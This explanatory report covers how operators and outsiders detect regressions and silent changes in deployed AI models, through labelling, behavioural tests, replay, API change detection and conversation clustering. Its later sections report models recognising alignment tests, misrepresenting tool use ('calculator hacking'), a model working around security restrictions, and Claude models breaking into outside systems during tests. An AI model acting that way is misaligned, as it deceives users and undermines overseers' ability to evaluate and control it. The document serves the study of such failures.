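Confidence is harder to apply to language models, which can give a correct answer a low probability because there are many ways to word it. To measure disagreement, a person or another model must first decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Even then, a chatbot that always gives last year's savings limit will show no disagreement, so the check will miss the error.

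The running bound on risk also works well for chatbots, because it can be used with any score that has fixed limits, such as a rating from 0 to 1. With ratings, however, it tracks the raters' opinions. OpenAI found that even clinicians often disagree about sensitive conversations, so replacing lenient raters with strict ones could look like a decline in the chatbot. Mixing some old replies into each new batch, without telling the raters which are which, would help to distinguish a change in the raters from a change in the chatbot.

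### What a few fresh labels add

A small number of labels can reveal a decline that no amount of unlabelled data can. In the benefits example, suppose the agency has caseworkers check 50 random recent decisions against the current rules and raises an alarm if at least four are wrong. If the error rate is still 2%, the alarm goes off 1.8% of the time. If the limit has changed and the error rate is 12%, it goes off 87% of the time. Detecting rare failures would take far more labels.

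Labels can also correct a cheaper signal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many generated by a model, and applies the idea to language models as well as classifiers. The basic estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on all cases + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the labelled cases.

Suppose a model judge marks 6% of 10,000 replies as bad. People then check a random 200 of the 10,000 and find 18 bad replies (9%), while the judge marked 12 of the same 200 (6%). The corrected estimate is 6 + (9 − 6) = 9%. Without any human labels, the operator would have believed the rate was 6%. If the judge missed eight bad replies and wrongly marked two good ones, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the 200 human labels alone. Adding the judge therefore improves precision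 as much as about 120 more human labels would.

Input tests, low confidence and disagreement can help an operator decide when to pay for labels. Kore and colleagues recommend input tests for this purpose. But if the operator labels cases only after an alarm, a change in the right answers may never trigger one, so the operator also has to keep labelling some randomly chosen cases.

The sample also has to change with the population. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because its patients were once 90% men. If the system is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the check gives an error rate of 9.2%. After the patients become 90% women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2%. An input test could alert the hospital to the change, but drawing the 100 cases at random from current patients would avoid the problem.

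## Which tests catch a regression before release?

Before release, an operator can choose a set of cases and run both the old and new versions on it. The hard part is choosing cases that will expose a regression nobody has anticipated. Some tests check a short list of things a system must always get right, while others replay hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

### Small tests of required behaviour

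A behavioural test checks one thing a system must do, using a small set of cases written for that purpose. Suppose an agency's chatbot answers questions about a housing benefit that people can claim if they have less than £10,000 in savings. To test a new version, the agency writes the question "I have [amount] in savings. Can I claim?" and fills in 50 amounts just below the limit and 50 just above it. If the old version got all 100 right and the new one gets 81, the agency knows that the new version makes more mistakes about the savings limit. The same 19 errors in a general test of 10,000 questions would lower the score by only about 0.2 percentage points.

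A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to the original. For example, the agency takes 500 real questions and adds £1,000 to the savings in each. Extra savings can never make someone eligible, so any answer that changes from "no" to "yes" is a failure. The paired-input tests for bias work the same way, except that the answer should not change. However, a chatbot that answers "no" to everyone would pass both tests, and so would one that still uses last year's limit.

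*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted these ideas from software engineering into CheckList, a method for testing language models. The tester fills in a table whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors. The columns are three kinds of test: simple cases with known answers, edits to the input that should leave the output unchanged, and edits that should move the output in a known direction.

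Researchers tested commercial products that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Google's product got 76.4% of simple negated sentences wrong, such as "I didn't love the food." Changing a place name altered its verdict on 20.8% of tweets about airlines, and adding an insult such as "You are lame" made its verdict more positive for 34.6%. Ordinary tests can miss such failures. Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although they had correctly classified over 91% of the sentences with negation in a standard test set.

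Those products date from 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but the evidence that the method helps testers is less dated. A Microsoft team that already tested its product extensively found many previously unknown bugs in a CheckList session of about five hours. In another study, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's templates and list of abilities found an average of 6.2 bugs worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those who worked without them.

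Passing a simple test proves much less than failing one. The commercial products all rated "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the products were not unfair enough to fail such a basic test.

### Running the same edits on two versions

Alteron, a tool built by Hossain and colleagues, uses metamorphic tests to check updates to text classifiers automatically:

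1. It applies ten kinds of edit, such as extra spaces, typing errors or an added negation, to labelled examples. It saves the results so that every later version gets the same test.
2. It runs the old and new versions on each example before and after the edit.
3. It keeps the examples that both versions classified correctly before the edit, and compares how often each version passes after it.
4. It flags a regression if the new version's pass rate has fallen by more than a set amount. For some kinds of edit a flag blocks the release, and for others it only produces a warning.

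Hossain and colleagues tested three successive updates to a small classifier: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization to 8 bits. In 81 comparisons, Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 appeared in tests that made superficial edits to the text, such as changing spaces or capitals or adding typing errors.

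Distillation caused the most regressions and quantization only one. This may be because distillation produces new weights, which may match the old model on clean text but not on misspelt text, while quantization only rounds the existing weights. The design also favours quantization, because the researchers compared the quantized model with the distilled one, so any weakness inherited from distillation did not count as a regression.

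This was a pilot on one older family of classifiers, much smaller than the models behind chatbots. Step 3 excludes negative flips on the unedited examples, so the operator has to count those separately.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar check for companies that build on another company's language model. The company writes down what its product needs, groups its tests by risk, and adopts a model update only if every group meets its threshold. For a coding assistant, the company might require more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured data to be in a valid format, and no security violations.

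In one small trial, researchers ran 25 prompts by hand, three to five times each, on seven Claude models. Results were mostly stable across models for password and database tasks, but not for tasks that required structured data. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data, which could break a program that expects a fixed format.

Chishti and colleagues found that one database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent update. Chance could also explain the change, because a prompt that fails 20% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and had no systematic way to choose prompts.

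### Comparing versions case by case

Once both versions have run on the same cases, the operator can examine every answer that changed. However, a single change may be due to chance, and there may be too many changed answers to read. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares versions by groups of similar cases, and tests this method on AI agents that repair software. It forms groups that the old version mostly solved or mostly failed, then runs a few cases from each group on the new version. It uses signs in the agent's logs, such as frequent switching between editing and testing, to estimate which groups have got worse, so that engineers can test those first. This found the affected groups sooner than testing in random order, which is a weak baseline.

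*BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for groups of cases where two models differ on text that has no single right answer. It does not require anyone to decide first which model is wrong.

An operator can also compare what the two versions choose to do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic:

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g(x) is the outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If a health chatbot's choice changes on 40 of 1,000 requests, D is 4%.

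D counts changes regardless of their direction. It is 4% if an update makes the chatbot send 40 people with chest pain to a nurse instead of answering them itself, and also 4% if an update does the reverse. Counting each kind of change separately would distinguish the two updates, but someone would still have to judge which is better. D also stays at zero if both versions answer every request, even when the new version's advice is dangerous, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well.

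The paper is conceptual and has no experiment. In practice, D also needs an allowance for randomness. If a chatbot passes a request to a nurse 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ on that request 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

### Searching for weak subgroups

Subgroup discovery looks for groups of cases with many errors that nobody has defined in advance. An influential method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe in three steps:

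1. Embed. A separate model, trained on images and their captions, turns each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar numbers.
2. Group. A clustering algorithm puts images together if they have similar content, the same label and similar outputs from the classifier under test. One group might be collapsed lungs that the classifier missed.
3. Describe. The method looks for words whose numbers are close to those of the group, ideally something like "no chest drain".

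Researchers tested Domino, a method for finding groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly, in 1,235 settings built to have known weak groups. For example, they made one kind of image rare in the training data. Domino found 36% of these groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of them.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of a grouping method, one that needs no labels, to test a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The method divided the images into 15 groups, 11 of which differed significantly in accuracy from the rest. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded details such as age and sex. In a group associated with overweight men, the classifier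 found only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The recorded details could not explain every difference, since two groups with similar profiles differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the classifier found.

The group with 61% accuracy is less of a discovery than it seems, because the search uses the classifier's outputs to form groups. The classifier had marked nearly every image in this group as showing an enlarged heart, and its positive results were right roughly 61% of the time.

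Someone then has to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 15 people looked at groups of images and described the model's weakness in each. The researchers then tested those descriptions on new images. People identified real weaknesses more often with Domino or a similar tool than with random errors. But a description that fitted more of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently.

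A search through many groups will also find some patterns due to chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, shuffle the group labels among the cases to see how large a gap chance can produce. They then test any pattern with a larger gap on cases the search has not used. In one search, a property of the questions seemed to change a language model's error rate by 36 points, but on new cases the gap was 5 points.

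This check can also reject real weaknesses. In simulations with 115 to 160 cases, it confirmed fewer than 10% of real gaps of 5 to 15 points. When there was no real pattern, it still reported a pattern in up to 8.5% of runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure followed by the same test on new cases did so in at most 1.6%.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer with a product already in use can test a new model on a random sample of recent conversations. The developer cuts each conversation off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and uses a model judge to count the bad replies. Because the sample reflects ordinary use, the rate of bad replies is also a forecast of the rate after release, which the developer can later check.

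In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replay at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools, before looking at the real rates. The table compares replay with OpenAI's usual test on prompts that had caused trouble before, and with the assumption that each rate would stay the same.

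| Forecast | Replay | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) | Difficult prompts: right in 7 of 13 (54%) |
| GPT-5.4 rate, all 20 kinds | Closer for 11 | Assuming no change: closer for 9 |
| GPT-5.4 rate, the 11 kinds that changed at least 1.5-fold | Closer for 8 | Assuming no change: closer for 3 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming no change, largely because many rates hardly changed. It was more useful for rates that changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning, but the developer cannot know in advance which rates those will be.

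Replay's worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. But replay with an automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. When the researchers later replayed conversations through that model, the audit found the behaviour.

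Replay cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also tests only one new reply per conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up as a user responds to the new model. The main study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, where other failures may occur.

Agents are harder to replay because an untested model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When this model could consult records including the original session and code, a judge asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

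Developers have the best conversations for replay, but outsiders can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Exam-style wording was a common clue, so 100 near-identical questions about savings would probably be easy to recognise as a test too.

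A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily do so unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour), but never in the ordinary coding and mathematics tests. Test recognition is therefore probably a small problem when checking whether a chatbot knows the savings limit, but a serious one when checking whether an agent will deceive its user.

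### Thresholds, prompt lines and staged release

Many operators use release gates, which block an update if a test score falls below a threshold. A strict gate can block good updates. Suppose an operator requires valid formatting in every one of 100 test cases. A version that gets the format right 99.9% of the time will fail this gate about 10% of the time, and one that gets it right 99% of the time will fail 63% of the time. If the current version is also right 99% of the time, the gate would probably reject it too.

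The operator could instead require the new version to be no more than one point worse than the current one. But ten updates could then each lose a point without raising an alarm, for a total decline of ten points. Comparing each update with a fixed older version as well would catch the cumulative decline.

An operator can check a system prompt by removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests, as Anthropic did when it found that a length limit had made its coding tool worse. This method misses a harm that two lines each cause on their own. If "be brief" and "use no more than 100 words" each make a chatbot leave out emergency warnings, the warnings will still be missing when only one of those lines is removed. Removing every possible pair of lines in turn would reveal the problem, but a prompt with 40 lines has 780 pairs to test.

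Since no set of tests covers everything, operators often release an update in stages, starting with a canary release and waiting for a fixed time before each larger stage. Suppose a chatbot has 2 million conversations a day, and the updated version handles 1% of them for two days, then 10% for two days, then all of them. If the operator discovers a fault after four days, the faulty version has handled 440,000 conversations, compared with 8 million if everyone had received it at once. If the operator takes 30 days to discover the fault, the totals are about 52 million and 60 million, so releasing in stages helps little.

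A small canary can also delay discovery. A fault that would cause 800 complaints a day at full release causes only eight when 1% of users have the update. The operator therefore has to score canary conversations for harmful behaviour instead of waiting for complaints.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release that exposed failures the existing tests had not covered. The company gave some of its own staff a model designed to work alone for long periods. Among other unwanted behaviours, the model worked around security restrictions when earlier models would have given up. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. But staff may use a model differently from the public, so such a trial can miss failures that affect other users.

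All these checks take time. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates contain a serious regression, and an operator's tests catch eight of them but also flag nine of the 90 good updates. If each false alarm takes three days to investigate, the operator spends 27 days on false alarms to catch eight regressions. A stricter threshold might catch a ninth regression but flag 27 good updates. Investigating the extra false alarms would take another 54 days, and only a quarter of all alarms would be real, so engineers may start to ignore them.

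Fifty-four days is probably too long to delay a release to avoid a slightly worse writing style, but it may be reasonable if the regression would make a health chatbot miss emergencies. Delay can also harm users if the update fixes dangerous replies to people in crisis, because they are left with the old version during testing. In that case, a shorter wait with closer monitoring may be safer.

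## How can outsiders tell that a hosted model has changed?

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so outsiders such as researchers, regulators and companies that build products on the model can only send it text and read the replies. Unlike the developer, they often lose access to the old version when a new one arrives, and they may not know that anything has changed.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

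An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In its best-known test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The study started a public argument, and many people concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability.

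But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, reports a second test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version classified nearly all of these as prime too, and the June version classified nearly all as composite, which suggests that only GPT-4's default answer had changed.

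The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites. The composite row below follows from the other two, if the original result for primes still holds:

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes answered correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites answered correctly | about 70% | 99.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June score is about what random guessing would get. The March version did better than the critique suggests, probably because most of these composites had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, whereas the critique's test excluded numbers with any factor below 30.

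Much of the decline came from the June version ignoring an instruction to think step by step. In response to that prompt, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The critique therefore distinguishes what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt, with the caveat that this is little help to a company whose product relied on the old behaviour.

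### A test for any difference

OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, so Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing different models. An outsider who doesn't know this has to infer it from samples. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original system gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the current system. The hypothesis to test is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every reply y.

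*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalised the problem this way. The samples from P can be older replies from the same service, so the tester can detect changes over time. If the model is open-weight, the tester can also run the published weights and check whether a commercial host is serving the same model.

Their test applies maximum mean discrepancy, described earlier for inputs, to the replies. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions of open models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a hosted model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those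 of the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

### One letter in, one token out

An outsider who wants to check every hour needs something cheaper. Some services return, along with each token, the logarithms of the highest probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

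1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this to collect an old set and a new set of equal size.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set.
4. Calculate the distance S = (1/n) · Σ |a_i − b_i|, where a_i and b_i are token i's old and new averages and n is the number of tokens.
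5. Pool the replies, split them at random many times, and recalculate S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the original.

Suppose three tokens have old average log probabilities of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0, and new averages of −0.3, −1.7 and −3.9. The distance is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.17. The first token is still by far the most likely, so someone reading the replies would hardly notice the change. But if only two of 1,000 random splits give a distance that large, the p-value is 0.002. The test needs the random splits because log probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests.

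One letter is enough because fine-tuning or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its response to almost any input. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open models, with changes as slight as one fine-tuning step. They compared the method with Gao and colleagues' test and a set of 100 algebra questions. AUC measures how well each method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones.

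| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's hourly requests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is very large. The costs assume one round of requests an hour. Each benchmark test compared ten rounds with ten others, so at that rate a monitor would need about ten hours to collect a new set of ten.

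Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, so some may be false alarms.

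Tests with a high threshold for detecting changes found none at 19 OpenAI endpoints. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examined 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI attaches to replies to identify the system's configuration. Over two months, none of six model names pointed to a stable enough configuration, including names with a fixed date. Both results can be right, because a provider can reconfigure its servers without changing the replies enough to pass a high threshold.

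The main limitation of log-probability tracking is access. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the method by refusing requests for very short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

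### Prompts that leave the model undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, remove the need for log probabilities by using "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of token. If two tokens lead the rest and their raw scores differ by d, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

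1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature. In a tie, d is zero and the model picks each token half the time. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the model now picks that token 51.2% of the time, a shift that would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it picks it 99.3% of the time. If one token had started with a clear lead, the low temperature would have hidden the update, because the model would have picked the same token before and after.

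To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Later checks send five of the chosen prompts three times each. If every prompt is still an exact tie between two answers, the chance that all three replies match is 1 in 4 for a single prompt, but only about 1 in 1,000 for all five.

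The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a benchmark of altered open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. At the same cost, the best alternative that also used only the text of replies reached 0.61. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They left out expensive endpoints, so the share may differ for the most capable models.

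In an earlier trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these. The host, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many weights.

### Providers that swap models part of the time

A host could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this for a share q of requests, the replies come from the mixture

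(1 − q) · P + q · R,

where R is the cheaper model's distribution. When q is small, most replies are genuine. A dishonest host could also recognise repeated test prompts and answer those with the real model.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, address both problems by sending ordinary user questions once each. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, so the method works only for models with open weights. The copy writes 100 replies to each question. The tester scores these and the host's reply by how far down the copy's ranking of likely tokens each chosen token falls, then ranks the host's score among the 100. If the host is serving the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the host's reply should fall in the top tenth for about 10 of 100 questions. If the host uses another model for 10% of requests and all of those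 replies fall in the top tenth, the expected count is 19.

Zhu and colleagues scored the test by averaging its power over all values of q from 0 to 1. Its average power against 4-bit compressed versions of three models was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' test. Both tests did worse against 8-bit versions, and for two of the three models they almost never detected the compression.

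Honest hosts also differ from one another because they choose their own temperature, system prompt and other settings. When *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated both tests to tolerate this variation, neither could detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The paper proposes adjusting for differences that affect all replies, then counting individual replies that remain very unlikely under the claimed model. This method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarm rates of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints presumed honest. However, when requests used default settings and allowed long replies, it never detected a 10% substitution with an older version of the same model served from its developer's platform.

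### From an alarm to a behavioural test

All these methods detect changes, whether or not the changes are harmful. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares replies to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The replies had shifted, but nothing suggests that they had become worse. In one of Zhu and colleagues' audits, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a host every time because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the host 21% of the time.

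Harm can also occur without triggering an alarm. If a provider weakens a filter that checks messages about suicide, the reply to the test prompt "x" stays the same. These methods also miss failures that existed before monitoring began and answers that have gone out of date.

A change detector is therefore most useful for deciding when to run a behavioural test suite. Suppose a public agency has built its benefits chatbot on a hosted model. It could proceed as follows:

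1. Run the suite on the current model several times and save every reply, because the old model may not be available later. The suite might cover savings limits, urgent cases and questions in Thai.
2. Collect reference samples for the detector, then check the endpoint every hour.
3. After an alarm, repeat the check and look for an announcement from the provider.
4. Run the suite again and compare the new replies with the saved ones, case by case.
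5. If important answers have become worse, switch to an older version or another model. If not, accept the new model and collect new reference samples.

If one run of the suite costs $50, including staff time to check doubtful answers, running it every day would cost $18,250 a year. If the agency instead runs it once a month and after each alarm from the detector, a year with 13 alarms, mostly false, would require 25 runs costing $1,250. The detector would add a few dollars. However, a harmful change that the detector misses could go unnoticed for up to a month, until the next scheduled run.

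### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need to investigate less if providers announced their changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models on 29 questions about versions, changelogs, safety evaluations and related matters. The companies earned an average of 44.4% of the available points, with scores ranging from 21.6% for Meta to 62.9% for Cohere.

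| Practice | Providers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documents how to request one fixed version | 5 |
| Has terms that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| Names the exact version tested in its safety report | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets outsiders link a published evaluation to the model being served | 0 |

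OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated version produced them, although customers can request a version dated 7 August 2025. Even if the names matched, outsiders would have to take the provider's word that the weights, system prompt and filters were the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

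A single rater assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so it isn't clear how closely two raters would agree. The count for benchmarking is especially open to dispute because it treats a ban on using a service to build competing products as a restriction on benchmarking. The scorecard measures only what companies disclose, so a company's score may not reflect how often it changes its models.

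Abraham and Bucknall argue that existing rules depend on vague terms such as "material change", and propose three specific triggers for disclosure:

- **Capability.** If an update moves benchmark scores or refusal rates past a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider repeats the full safety evaluation.
- **Drift.** If replies to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, the provider updates its documentation.
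- **Component.** If the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, it publishes a log entry within a fixed period.

The component trigger would have covered the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt. The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has set yet, and a provider could tune its model to stay within them on the chosen prompts while its behaviour changed on other prompts.

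Providers have reasons not to announce every change. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to object to the cost of compliance, greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Ristea and Mavroudis note that many unannounced changes are ordinary maintenance, safety improvements or ways of managing demand. Readers might also miss an important change in a log with several entries a day. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the host DeepInfra almost every time it ran.

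Secrecy is easier to defend when a provider changes a filter to stop people from getting round it, because a detailed notice could help them find another way. A dated entry reading "safety filter changed" would reveal much less and still give customers a reason to rerun their tests.

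## How are harmful failures found and reported in live use?

An alarm or a test can show that a system has got worse, but someone still has to find the harmful outputs among millions of ordinary ones, work out what caused them, and tell the people affected.

### From a bad answer to a repair

The path usually has five steps:

1. **Collect.** The operator draws a random sample of conversations, or takes those that a user, a filter or a model judge has flagged.
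2. **Review.** Staff read them and decide which outputs are harmful.
3. **Group.** They put similar cases together, to separate a pattern from a one-off mistake.
4. **Diagnose.** Engineers reproduce the failure and trace it to a component.
5. **Check.** They test the repair, then watch the failure rate in live use.

Harmful answers can be missed at each stage of review. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers in a month and the agency samples 10% of conversations, which contain 100 of those answers. A model judge flags 80 of them, along with some false alarms. Reviewers have time to check half of the flags, so they read 40 harmful answers and recognise 30, leaving 970 of the original 1,000 unrecognised. If those 30 are spread evenly across ten subjects, each subject has only three cases, too few to look like a pattern.

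Failures missed at the first step, the search, are hard to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and those contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered these tests in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained any. The review found the same four cases and no others as severe.

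Diagnosing a failure depends on what the operator has stored. If the log holds only the chatbot's reply, engineers can't tell whether the error came from the model, the system prompt or a document the chatbot looked up.

The number of harmful answers can fall by chance after a repair. If ten subjects each average 20 harmful answers a month, the highest count in any one month will be about 27 by chance alone. If the team then edits the system prompt for that subject, its count will probably fall back towards 20 even if the edit did nothing. Applying the repair to a random half of conversations avoids this mistake, because the team can compare the two halves over the same period.

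### Grouping conversations without reading them

Human review is slow and exposes private conversations to strangers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations in bulk. A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers and uses these to group similar summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

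Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then removes any remaining descriptions that contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. In a separate test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

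The 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, not how well it recognises bad answers. If analysts cluster conversations by the user's request, right and wrong answers about savings limits end up in the same group, and the group looks normal. To separate them, analysts have to cluster by the assistant's behaviour instead.

Clio discards clusters below a minimum size, which protects privacy but removes rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. If a failure affects ten conversations in every million, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 1,000 cases daily. A sample of one million would contain only about ten, and Clio would discard them. A sample of ten million would contain about 100, which is enough if they form one cluster. If they split evenly among five subjects, each cluster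 would have only 20, and Clio would discard them all.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the privacy audit, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This version found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. It also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had flagged only 31% of conversations in one cluster of requests for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and had wrongly flagged résumé advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

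Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It works best for harm that is common enough to form a pattern but too subtle to stand out in one conversation.

### A week of Claude conversations

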